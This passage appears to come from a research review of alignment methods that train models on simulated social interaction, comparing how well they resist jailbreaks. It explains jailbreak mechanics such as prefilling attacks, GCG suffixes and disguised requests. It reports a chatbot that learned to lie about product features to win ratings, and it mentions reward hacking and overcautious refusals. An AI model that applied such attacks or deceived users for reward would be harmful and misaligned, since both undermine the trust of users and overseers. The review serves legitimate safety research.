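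The critiques in this example aren't very good. Two of the six are identical, and another treats the robber's arrest as a conflict with the value of upholding the law, even though the arrest upholds it. The summary is still sensible, but for a question so plainly about a crime, perhaps any reminder that robbery hurts people would have been enough to produce one.

Simulating a scene also made a 7-billion-parameter model take about 100 times as long to answer. The researchers therefore use simulation to make training data, starting from 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful prompts in Anthropic's preference dataset. They fine-tune the model on the resulting answers and on dialogue from the scenes, after which it answers without simulating anything.

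This last step is ordinary SFT, so it does nothing to make the bad first answers less probable. The SFT-only models in Liu and colleagues' experiment did badly when the prompt contained a bad answer, so a model trained with MATRIX might have the same weakness.

### A theorem about better criticism

The MATRIX researchers also offer a mathematical argument that their method beats the critique step of Constitutional AI. They model that step as a fixed critique, the same for every question, whereas MATRIX writes critiques for the question at hand. Their theorem gives a condition under which MATRIX is at least as likely as the fixed critique to produce a harmless and helpful answer, whatever the question:

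√ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^−λ)

Here ξ (xi) is the fixed critique's highest success rate on any single question. If the critique turns the first answer into a good one 10% of the time for most questions, but 40% of the time for the question where it works best, then ξ is 0.4.

The other quantity, λ (lambda), limits how much better MATRIX's critiques work together than separately. Suppose a scene produces n critiques. Let P_all be the probability that a revision using all of them is good. Let P_each be the probability that n separate revisions, each using a single critique, would all be good. The theorem assumes that some λ satisfies the following for every n:

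(1/n) · log( P_all / P_each ) ≤ λ

If λ is 0.5, then e^−λ is about 0.61, the inner square root is about 0.63, and the right-hand side of the theorem's condition is about 0.37. Squaring that gives a limit on ξ of about 0.14. The limit is about 0.48 if λ is 0.1, and about 0.04 if λ is 1.

The researchers consider the condition easy to meet, but they measured neither quantity. They expect ξ to be small because they think general rules are too abstract to guide an unaligned model. That might keep the average success rate low, but ξ is the rate on the most favourable question. A rule against helping with crime probably works well on at least one question about crime, and one such question is enough to violate the condition. In a test of revised answers from a 13-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the answer from the fixed critique to the one from MATRIX in 34% of comparisons on one dataset.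 A preferred answer isn't always harmless, but this result is hard to reconcile with the fixed critique almost never succeeding.

Most of the theorem's result also comes directly from the assumption about λ. As the number of critiques grows, this assumption comes to mean that a typical single critique succeeds with a probability of at least e^−λ, or 61% if λ is 0.5. The researchers also assume that all the critiques together do at least as well as any one of them. So the theorem roughly amounts to the claim that a method whose typical critique works 61% of the time will beat a method that never works more than 14% of the time, which is true but hardly needs a proof.

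The proof also lets the number of interactions grow without limit, so a useful one is certain to occur eventually, but the experiments allow at most 12. It treats the interactions as independent draws, although each event in a scene depends on earlier ones and the bank scene produced the same critique twice. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would apply only to answers revised with the help of a simulation, not to the fine-tuned model, and it makes no comparison with RLHF.

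### How MATRIX scored

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model won and lost on each dataset's 100 prompts. The rest were ties. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders.

| Opponent | HH | PKU-SafeRLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned base model | 84 / 6 | 80 / 11 | 84 / 2 | 82 / 9 |
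| Fixed critique and revision, then SFT | 89 / 5 | 81 / 11 | 76 / 6 | 90 / 6 |
| RLAIF | 84 / 10 | 80 / 15 | 71 / 10 | 72 / 10 |
| RLCD | 66 / 21 | 62 / 18 | 44 / 41 | 50 / 33 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65 / 26 | 64 / 30 | 74 / 21 | 58 / 33 |

MATRIX beat RLAIF by 84% to 10% on HH. But MATRIX also won 84% of its comparisons with the untuned model there, so this RLAIF model was hardly better than one with no alignment training. The RLAIF model also scored 7.41 on Vicuna-Bench, a test of general ability, compared with 8.37 for the untuned model and 8.49 for the MATRIX model. The result shows that MATRIX worked better on this base model than this version of RLAIF did, but it is much weaker evidence about RLAIF with a capable judge.

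RLCD was a stronger baseline. It builds preference pairs by prompting a model once for a good answer and once for a bad one, and needs no simulated characters. The researchers trained their version of RLCD with DPO. On AdvBench, MATRIX won 44% of comparisons with RLCD and lost 41%. With 100 prompts, that difference could easily be chance, but MATRIX had a clear lead on the other three datasets.

All of these figures are harder to interpret because GPT-4 was instructed to consider helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail as well as harmlessness. MATRIX training tends to produce longer answers, and a refusal with a long explanation may beat a short one without being any safer.

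The researchers partly addressed this by having GPT-4 judge harmlessness alone on HH. MATRIX then beat RLAIF by 72% to 10% and RLCD by 46% to 16%. Its lead over RLCD shrank from 45 points to 30, and ties with RLCD rose from 13% to 38%. So some of the original advantage came from qualities other than safety, but much of it remained.

Thirty-five volunteers also compared MATRIX with GPT-4 itself, rating answers to 100 harmful questions from PKU-SafeRLHF. They gave 875 ratings for each of two MATRIX models, with 13 and 30 billion parameters, and preferred both to GPT-4. This is an impressive result for models of that size, but one of the published examples suggests that the volunteers may have preferred longer, more detailed answers rather than safer ones. Both GPT-4 and the MATRIX model refused to explain how to burn a car to destroy evidence, but GPT-4's refusal was one sentence long, while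 the MATRIX model's ran to four paragraphs and mentioned legal penalties, air pollution and the risk of the fire spreading. The longer refusal also recommended a lawyer to anyone worried about protecting evidence, although the user had asked about destroying it.

### What the MATRIX comparisons leave out

The researchers trained none of their own models on human feedback, and the only trained models in the comparisons that had learned from it were OpenAI's finished products, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Those products differ from the MATRIX models in size, training data and almost everything else, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The nearest substitute was a reward model that picked the best of 16 answers from the untuned base model. Answers that the base model revised with a simulated scene beat the selected answers in 75% to 84% of comparisons, but selecting from an unaligned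 model's answers doesn't train it to give better ones.

The harmful requests were also direct. AdvBench comes from research on automated jailbreaks, but the MATRIX researchers used only its plain harmful instructions. They didn't disguise the requests as fiction, add text designed to prevent a refusal, or keep rewording requests that failed. A MATRIX model that refuses to explain how to rob a bank might still explain it to someone who claims to be writing a film.

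The comparison with Stable Alignment has a different problem, which is that the researchers tested their own version of it because, they said, its training code was unavailable. They kept the society of 100 agents but used the untuned base model instead of OpenAI's models to play all the peers and supply the feedback and ratings. They also trained only with SFT on the highest-rated answers, leaving out the contrastive loss, the training in criticism, and the realignment data, which was meant to help the model resist jailbreaks.

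Unsurprisingly, the rebuilt model was only slightly harder to beat than the untuned one. When asked about the car, it called the plan a serious crime and then listed ways to carry it out. MATRIX's wins over this model are little evidence of how it would compare with the model that Liu and colleagues released. They suggest that having a hundred agents talk to one another isn't much use if none of them gives good feedback.

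### Rewarding a model for reaching agreement

MATRIX simulates a scene first and trains afterwards, while in newer work the model often learns from the interaction itself. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, by having it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. The two copies receive a dilemma and opposing aims. For example, a therapist might learn that a client committed a crime that someone else is in prison for. One copy is told to protect confidentiality and the other to seek justice for the prisoner.

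The copies have up to seven turns to find a plan that both accept. GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed. If they have, the model writes up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. If they haven't, the reward is zero.

The software runs eight negotiations for each dilemma and compares each one's reward with the group average. If seven negotiations score 4 and one fails, the failed one falls far below the average, and training makes that kind of dialogue less likely. The reward depends on the final write-up, but training changes the probabilities of the dialogue that led to it, in order to improve the model's negotiating as well as its summaries.

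The score measures "Collective Agency", an objective made up of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. This objective is quite different from harmlessness because it favours agreements that expand what people can do.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared the negotiating model with the original Qwen model and with a single-agent model, which was trained for Collective Agency without negotiation. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. When the models sampled their answers with some randomness, the negotiating model's solutions to conflicts won about 63% of decided comparisons against the original and 73% against the single-agent model. It also needed fewer rounds to reach agreement. But on Collective Agency, it only matched the single-agent model on conflict questions and lost to it on open-ended ones, winning about 40% of decided comparisons.

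The study comes closest to testing robustness with its open-ended questions, which differ in form from the negotiation tasks. The negotiating model beat the original on them by only 52% to 48% when the models chose their most probable words. The single-agent model did better, which isn't surprising because it had trained on questions of that kind. The study tests whether training in negotiation improves negotiation, and it includes no adversarial prompts or RLHF baseline. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the negotiation from that of the dilemmas or the opposing aims.

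In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play every participant in a conversation and rewarded each role for its social performance. The model improved at persuasion, empathy and seeking compromise. GPT-5 supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-5 scores highly. The paper also reports reward hacking as a practical problem.

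*CONSCIENTIA* (2026), which studies deception and trust among agents in a simulated New York City, gives a reason why comparisons with standard methods are uncommon. In a long interaction, problems may build up gradually, with no single bad step to penalise and no clear pair of answers to compare, so SFT, DPO and standard reinforcement learning are not "plug-and-play" baselines there. This is a fair point about training but a weaker reason for not comparing the finished models, since anyone can test two models on the same jailbreaks however they were trained.

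### Simulating consequences before giving feedback

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps MATRIX's idea of imagining consequences and does compare the result with RLHF-style training. It had a model predict a chain of social events that might follow from its advice, identify groups those events would affect, such as small business owners, and write feedback from their point of view. A base model revised its answers using this feedback and was trained on the revisions with DPO.

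The trained model won more often than it lost against both RLAIF and Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. GPT-4o judged the tests, which used AdvBench, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Only WildGuardMix includes elaborate adversarial prompts. The base models were again Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, but GPT-4o-mini predicted the events, which reintroduces a stronger teacher. Sun and colleagues argue, however, that a model which only predicts events needn't be aligned.

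Before the final training, the model still used simulation for each answer. This method beat three other ways of improving answers in 92% to 95% of comparisons on the direct requests in AdvBench, but in only 52% to 61% on WildGuardMix. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to long stories that hide a harmful request. If the model misses the hidden request, it predicts the consequences of the story instead. Simulating consequences may therefore help least against disguised requests, which matter most for jailbreak resistance.

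Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison with RLHF in *RLHS*. They trained shopping chatbots with two methods. In the first, a simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, and in the second, the customer made a decision and saw a simulated outcome before rating it. They call the first method RLHF, but a 70-billion-parameter language model played the customers, so it was RLAIF.

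Immediate ratings taught the chatbot to please customers in the moment. It might say that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't, and the customer would find out only after buying it. Simulated outcomes remove much of this incentive, because the simulator generates what happens next without relying on the chatbot's claims. A lie may still lead to a sale, but the simulated customer ends up with a television that lacks 8K resolution.

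Liang and colleagues then tested versions of both chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their needs. Utility was −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet their needs and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product was suitable, utility was higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option, up to a maximum of 1.

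| Result with human participants | Immediate feedback | Feedback after simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots had trained only on shopping, but the one trained with simulated outcomes also did better on other subjects in TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness. Its average accuracy on questions about hallucination was 0.50, against 0.44 for the base model and 0.43 for the version with immediate feedback. It also refused more often to reveal private information (0.71, against 0.62 and 0.58 respectively).

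This is good evidence that simulation can improve on an RLHF-style method, and that some of the benefit carries over to a different subject. The setting favoured simulation, though, because the customers couldn't see the products' features, so their immediate ratings were bound to be unreliable. The simulation also involved only a customer, a chatbot and a simulated outcome, rather than a society. The tests covered honesty and privacy, but had no opponent trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

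### Peer feedback on jailbreaks

The strongest results against jailbreaks using simulated feedback come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*. They trained two agents together, one to answer users and one to comment on the answers. The first gets a reward of 1 for an answer that is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise. The second gets +1 when its comments turn a bad answer into a good one and −1 when they make a good answer bad. It also gets a reward for correctly identifying unsafe answers and needless refusals, so that it learns when not to comment.

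On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, unsafe answers fell from 39.0% with the base model to 4.6% with the pair. Needless refusals on another test also fell, from 45.3% to 9.9%, so the pair didn't become safer simply by refusing more.

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the trained agent's detailed comments with a standard sentence that always correctly stated whether the answer was unsafe or too cautious. This worked less well. The result supports one of the main ideas behind simulated societies, that an explanation is more useful than a verdict, but it shows this only for revising an answer, not for what a model retains after training.

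Both agents also remain in use after training, so an attacker has to get past the pair. The 4.6% is their combined result and doesn't measure how well the answering agent would resist alone, which is what Stable Alignment and MATRIX set out to improve.

A similar drop is possible without training. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, told models to act as, for example, a mother or a school principal, and had critics in the same roles check the answers. With DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. Some of this drop may be overcaution. In one example, a user asks how somebody might try to discredit legitimate dissent, which a journalist could have good reasons to ask, and the model refuses, citing its values as a mother and a principal. Even so, training a model on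 simulated social feedback should have to outperform giving the same model a prompt like this.

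## Did the gains come from the society or from the data it produced?

A small model trained on the records of a simulated society might become more robust for any of four reasons. Exchanges between agents may teach it something that a single author's text would not. It may benefit from imitating a stronger model, since a 7-billion-parameter model that imitates GPT-4 will probably behave better whether or not GPT-4 was interacting with other agents. The training examples may resemble the test. Finally, the simulation may produce a lot of varied text, which helps most kinds of training.

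Developers have a reason to build simulated societies if interaction is responsible for the gains. Otherwise, a single model and a good set of prompts might produce the same gains with fewer resources. The evidence comes mostly from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one part of a method and measure what is lost. The ablations in Stable Alignment and MATRIX are informative, but neither paper has a set that separates all four explanations.

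### Training examples that resemble the test

Stable Alignment's realignment examples have nearly the same form as HH-A, since both put a bad answer in the prompt. Liu and colleagues describe the bad answer in the training prompts as a "preview" of the behaviour that a jailbreak is meant to produce. The model had therefore trained on thousands of prompts built like those in the test.

Liu and colleagues added the training stages one at a time. The table compares the results with those of their RLHF baseline and of RRHF.

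| Model | HH | HH-A | Effect of the bad answer | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (TRLX) | 5.69 | 5.22 | −0.47 | 0.31 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 | −0.16 | 0.38 |
| Imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 | −0.16 | 0.40 |
| Imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 | +0.03 | 0.47 |
| All three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | +0.88 | 0.53 |

Realignment raised the HH-A score by 1.64 points, more than half of the 3.01-point lead over RLHF. Imitation accounts for another 1.05 points and self-critic training for 0.32.

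Before realignment, the bad answer in the prompt made almost no difference to the model's score. Afterwards, the model scored 0.88 points higher with the bad answer than without it. Self-critic examples also put an answer in the prompt, and training on them helped more on HH-A than on ordinary questions, though the effect was small.

Imitation alone scored within 0.03 points of RRHF on both HH and HH-A, which makes sense because both methods learn from several rated answers to the same question. Nearly all of Stable Alignment's advantage over RRHF therefore came from the two stages whose prompts contain answers. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the other methods' prompts ever contained a bad answer. If they didn't, Stable Alignment was the only model in the HH-A comparison that had been trained on the test's format.

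Still, resemblance to the test can't fully explain the gains. Realignment also raised the score on ordinary questions, which contain no bad answer to reject, from 6.56 to 7.35. If the same 0.79-point improvement carried over to HH-A, only the remaining 0.85 points of the gain there would be specific to prompts that contain a bad answer. Realignment also raised scores slightly on Moral Stories (0.72 to 0.78) and MIC (0.68 to 0.73), and negligibly on ETHICS (0.64 to 0.65).

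The TruthfulQA scores help explain why Stable Alignment beat RRHF by so much on that test. Imitation alone was hardly better than RRHF, and almost all of the gap appeared when the model started writing feedback. The model could have gained from practice in criticising false answers, or from knowledge passed on by the larger models that wrote its training feedback.

One weakness of these ablations is that each stage adds more training data as well as a new kind of prompt. Liu and colleagues also added the stages in only one order. A better test would replace the realignment examples with an equal number of extra imitation examples. If the HH-A score stayed near 8.2, the kind of prompt would not matter much, but if it fell back towards 6.6, the kind of prompt would be responsible for the gain.

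### Recovery examples without a society

Other researchers have trained models on examples that begin badly and end well, without simulating a society. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that much safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available, safety-trained chatbot, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Once an answer had got past such an opening, the model behaved much more like one without safety training.

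The reason is easiest to see by splitting the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x into two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the harmful answer. If training lowers the probability of that token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest of the answer, given that token, at 0.9, the harmful answer has a probability of only 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But if an attacker can write the first token for the model, the probability of completing the harmful answer is 0.9.

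In a prefilling attack, the user supplies the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Some companies allow prefilling for harmless reasons, such as controlling the answer's format, and it is possible with all openly available models. Qi and colleagues found that prefilling a few harmful tokens raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 50%.

They also explain that RLHF may leave this weakness in place because the reward model scores answers that the language model writes itself. Once the model refuses nearly every harmful request from the start, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so training gives it little practice in recovering from one. SFT gives it little practice too, because people don't naturally write half of a burglary guide and then refuse to continue.

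Qi and colleagues filled the gap with "safety recovery examples". Each consists of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and a refusal that the model must produce next. For example, instructions for making a bomb break off in the middle of the first step and are followed by an apology. Half of the time, the harmful beginning was between 1 and 100 tokens long, and otherwise it was left out. The researchers used only 256 of these examples, a hundredth of the number of realignment examples in Stable Alignment's larger dataset. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers.

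| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

GCG is an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request, usually to make the model open its answer with a phrase like "Sure, here is". The attack with varied sampling settings changes how randomly the model picks its words until a harmful answer appears. Neither attack puts harmful text directly into the answer, so the benefit extended beyond the exact form of the training examples. The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

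Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found limits to this kind of training in *Any-Depth Alignment*, which tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had received it. When they prefilled 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused to continue in only 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the dataset. The original model almost never refused, so this is far better, but it suggests that the training moved the weak point further into the answer without removing it. Recovery training didn't help Gemma against AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites the request. The attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the original model. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) makes a similar general criticism, that training on adversarial examples generalises poorly to new types of attack.

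More encouraging results come from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a controlled test of whether the form of the data matters. They trained two copies of a model on the same 5,000 prompts with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. For one copy, some prompts came with the start of a flawed line of reasoning, which the model had to overcome to earn a reward. The flawed reasoning was unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones.

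| Test of the 8-billion-parameter model | Same training without flawed reasoning | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers when harmful reasoning is prefilled | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers on WildJailbreak | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Safe answers to requests disguised as code | 52–63% | 79–85% |
| Safe answers under GCG | 71.0% | 88.1% |
| Helpfulness on harmless but sensitive-sounding requests | 78.0 | 91.9 |

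Except in the test with prefilled reasoning, the attacks were unlike the flawed beginnings used in training. The model also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything.

Peng and colleagues then varied the added reasoning. When they supplied safe reasoning for the harmful requests, the model did worse than with no added reasoning, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing what it had received. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit. It also mattered little which model wrote the flawed reasoning. In another experiment, models trained with flawed reasoning from a 1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one gave safe answers to 89.9% and 90.7% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 80.7% without any flawed reasoning.

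*AdvChain* (2025) similarly fine-tunes reasoning models on flawed steps followed by corrections. Like the other recovery methods, it does not require agents to discuss one another's answers.

This research supports Stable Alignment's idea of training on mistakes and repairs, but weakens the case that a society has to supply them. It doesn't prove that the realignment data worked the same way. Realignment puts the bad text in the user's prompt, whereas recovery training puts it in the model's own answer or reasoning. HH-A also closely resembles Stable Alignment's training data, whereas Peng and colleagues tested several jailbreaks that looked nothing like theirs.

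### How much did the teacher contribute?

The most direct test of the society's contribution in Stable Alignment is Liu and colleagues' "single teacher" ablation, in which one agent generates the data. The scores below are for ordinary questions (HH), toxic prompts (RealToxicPrompts) and general knowledge (MMLU). Higher is better on all three.

| Base model and training | HH | Toxic prompts | MMLU |
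|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B, Alpaca only | 5.49 | 10.6 | 33.7 |
| LLaMA-1 7B, data from one agent | 7.22 | 11.5 | 33.9 |
| LLaMA-1 7B, data from the society | 7.35 | 13.7 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Alpaca only | 5.73 | 10.9 | 42.6 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, data from one agent | 7.26 | 12.2 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, data from the society | 7.42 | 14.2 | 43.3 |

On ordinary questions with LLaMA-1, the society's data improved on Alpaca by 1.86 points and one agent's data improved on it by 1.73, about 93% as much. With LLaMA-2, one agent's data achieved about 91% of the society's gain. The gaps between the society's data and one agent's data, 0.13 and 0.16 points, could easily be chance with 200 test questions.

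On the toxic prompts, however, one agent's data produced only 29% of the society's gain with LLaMA-1 and 39% with LLaMA-2. This is the paper's best evidence that the society contributed something, and it concerns a kind of robustness. A model that answers ordinary questions decently may still need data from more than one agent to stay polite when given a toxic prompt.

Liu and colleagues report no single-agent score on HH-A, the test on which Stable Alignment had its largest lead over RLHF. Without that score, the ablation can't show whether the society caused that lead. A model trained on one agent's data might have scored 8.2 or 6.5, and those scores would support different conclusions.

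Liu and colleagues say the scores are lower because a lone agent can't improve during the simulation, so its records can be no better than its initial behaviour. If that is right, the society helps by improving its members' answers. The small model benefits from training on those answers, but needn't learn anything from the social interaction that produced them. An agent that criticised and revised its own drafts might improve in the same way.

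The society's feedback is closer to self-criticism than it sounds. The feedback prompt contains the question and the draft, but nothing about the agent giving the feedback and none of its memories. One model plays the whole society, so the comments from ten neighbours are ten samples from that model with the same instructions. They may still be useful, since the model can catch a problem in one sample that it misses in another, but asking one agent for ten comments should give much the same result.

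Liu and colleagues also compared the society with what they call vanilla distillation, in which the agents have no memory. They report that data from multi-agent interaction made learning faster and the final model better. But the two setups differ in both memory and interaction, so the benefit might come from an agent remembering its earlier corrections, which wouldn't require other agents.

A further ablation tests whether Stable Alignment was passing on the RLHF training of two of its three agent models. Liu and colleagues repeated the simulation using only agents without RLHF training, such as text-davinci-002. The HH-A score was 8.22, compared with 8.21 for the usual mix of agents (given as 8.23 elsewhere in the paper). With LLaMA-2, the corresponding scores were 8.33 and 8.34.

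So a high HH-A score didn't require agents trained with a reward model. This supports the method, because RLHF in the agents can't be what raised the score. Replacing GPT-4 with an older model didn't lower the HH-A score either, which fits the view that the form of the prompts matters more there than the quality of the teacher. It may also mean that HH-A can't distinguish between models this good.

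The result doesn't rule out distillation, however. Text-davinci-002 had 175 billion parameters, 25 times as many as LLaMA 7B, and could already follow instructions. The description of this ablation also mentions changing only the agents, so ChatGPT may still have played the observers. If so, its RLHF training influenced which answers the small model learned to prefer.

Earlier training of the small model made little difference. Without the Alpaca instruction data, LLaMA-1 scored 8.25 on HH-A after Stable Alignment, and LLaMA-2 scored 8.29. Skipping a separate round of SFT barely changed the HH and toxicity scores. The improvement therefore came from the Stable Alignment data rather than from the earlier training.

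Liu and colleagues are fairly open about the role of larger models. They write that their approach "seems to echo these recent findings" by Gudibande and colleagues, who found that small models trained on a large model's output became much safer, even if they didn't match its knowledge or reasoning. Liu and colleagues also kept LLaMA 7B out of the simulation because they were concerned that training a model on its own output would degrade it. As a result, they didn't test a teacher as weak as the student.

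The MATRIX paper's rebuilt version of Stable Alignment included that condition, but it also lacked the realignment data and the contrastive loss, so we can't tell from its poor results which of the three changes mattered.

### What simulation adds in MATRIX

MATRIX doesn't learn from a stronger teacher model, so its ablations are a better test of whether simulation adds anything. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, the revised answers were harmless more often when scenes had more agents or allowed more interactions. MATRIX won slightly more than 50% of its comparisons with critiques from a single interaction, and over 70% with critiques from more than four.

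This suggests that a longer scene with more characters helps, but each interaction also gives the model another critique to use when it revises its answer. The ablation would be more convincing if it included a version with the same number of critiques but no characters, such as a list of eight ways the answer could go wrong.

A comparison with LLM Debate, in which several copies of a model answer the same question and discuss their answers, gives some idea of whether conversation is enough. Answers revised with MATRIX beat the debated answers in 71% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and beat the model's unrevised answers in 81% to 91%, so debated answers were only slightly harder to beat than unrevised ones. The MATRIX paper argues that debaters who all receive the same task can all fail in the same way, whereas the characters in MATRIX have different interests. This suggests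 that the gains come from imagining the consequences for different people, and that having several agents talk is not enough by itself.

Those results are for answers revised during a simulation. Another ablation tests the fine-tuned model with different training data. The percentages below show how often the fine-tuned model beat the untuned 30-billion-parameter model on HH, excluding ties. MT-Bench tests general conversational ability.

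| Training data | Fine-tuned model alone | Fine-tuned model with further simulation | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answers to harmful requests | 89.3% | 21.4% | 6.50 |
| The same plus answers to helpful requests | 85.2% | 63.3% | 6.94 |
| The same plus dialogue from the scenes | 93.3% | 95.6% | 6.99 |

Adding the dialogue raised the win rate from 85.2% to 93.3%. This is the closest MATRIX comes to showing that a model learns something from the interaction that it doesn't learn from the final answers. But the difference is small for a test with 100 prompts. If about 90 comparisons in each condition had a winner, its standard error is almost 5 points. The dialogue also adds training text, and the gain over training only on the answers to harmful requests is just 4 points.

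The effect on further simulation is much larger. A model trained only on answers to harmful requests became so poor at simulating scenes that its revised answers usually lost to the untuned model's. Perhaps a model that has learned mainly to refuse can't convincingly play characters such as bank robbers. The clearest benefit of including the scenes' dialogue in the training data was that the model kept its ability to simulate and could improve its answers again.

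The strength of the simulating model also matters. The researchers had models of different sizes write the first answer and run the simulation, then compared the revised answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the first answer and a 30-billion-parameter model ran the simulation, the revised answers won 61% of comparisons. When the models swapped roles, they won 47%. A better simulator helped more than a better first draft, which suggests that a society of weak agents is a poor substitute for a society of capable ones.

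The MATRIX paper argues that simulation activates moral knowledge the model already has, rather than creating new knowledge. On this account, a language model learns a great deal about social norms from its training text, but this knowledge is scattered and the model often fails to use it until it plays the people affected by an answer. This plausibly explains how an unaligned model can improve with no outside help, since a model is unlikely to learn that bank robbery frightens people just by talking to itself.

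Qi and colleagues' experiments offer some support. A version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model could already continue a refusal once it was started. Similarly, *J-Anchor* (2026) found that as an attacker supplies more of a harmful answer, a model's tendency to refuse weakens faster than its ability to recognize harm. In both cases, the model had the relevant ability but didn't use it.

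If activation is the right explanation, though, many other methods could do the same thing. Five words at the start of an answer also activate a model's knowledge of how to refuse, and an instruction to answer as a school principal might too. To be worth the extra effort, simulation would have to produce better judgment than these methods, for example by helping a model notice harm to someone the request doesn't mention.

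### More data, or more varied data

Simulations can also produce large amounts of text at low cost, and agents with different histories might raise topics that a single writer wouldn't. *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation* (2024), which describes a different simulator also called MATRIX, makes this argument. The simulator's agents have life goals and are more likely to communicate with similar agents. The paper argues that this interaction creates richer and more complex scenarios than large collections of agent profiles that never interact.

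That is a reason to expect interaction to increase variety, but variety can also come from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues chart the verbs and objects in their data's instructions and find them more diverse than those in Alpaca or in Anthropic's comparison data. The agents, however, didn't write the questions they discussed, so the chart is little evidence of whether their interaction made the answers, criticisms and revisions more varied than one agent's would have been.

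Neither project tests the effect of data quantity separately from the effect of interaction. Stable Alignment's stages and MATRIX's dialogue both add data, and a single agent may produce less data than a hundred agents. Some of the apparent benefit of interaction could therefore come from the extra examples.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A fair test would use the same questions and the same teacher model in two conditions. In the society condition, an agent would draft an answer, other agents would comment on it, and the first agent would revise it. In the solo condition, an agent would draft an answer, write the same number of comments itself, and revise it without seeing other agents' output. In both conditions, agents would remember their own earlier answers, so memory couldn't explain a difference in results.

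The researchers would then turn both sets of records into the same number of training examples, with the same prompt formats in the same proportions. If a quarter of the society's examples put a bad answer in the prompt, a quarter of the solo teacher's would too. They would train two copies of a small model, one on each set, with identical settings. They would then test both copies on HH-A, jailbreaks unlike anything in training, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

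If the two models did equally well, a single teacher could replace the society. If the society's model did better only on HH-A, interaction would have helped only with a familiar format. If it also did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests, that would be good evidence that interaction makes models more robust.

Even then, the society's records might be better because they are more varied. Researchers could check by asking the solo teacher to comment from several viewpoints, such as a shop owner's and a customer's, until its records were about as varied as the society's. If the advantage disappeared, variety would explain it; otherwise, something about agents responding to one another would.

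Three further changes, made in both conditions, would measure the other explanations.

| Change | What a large drop in robustness would mean |
|---|---|
| Remove bad answers from the training prompts but keep the number of examples the same | The form of the examples matters. A drop only on HH-A would point to resemblance to the test, while a drop on other jailbreaks too would point to a more general skill of recovering from bad beginnings. |
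| Replace the strong teacher with the small model itself | Much of the original gain was distillation. |
| Use half as many examples, keeping the mix the same | The amount of data matters, and methods that generate more of it have an advantage. |

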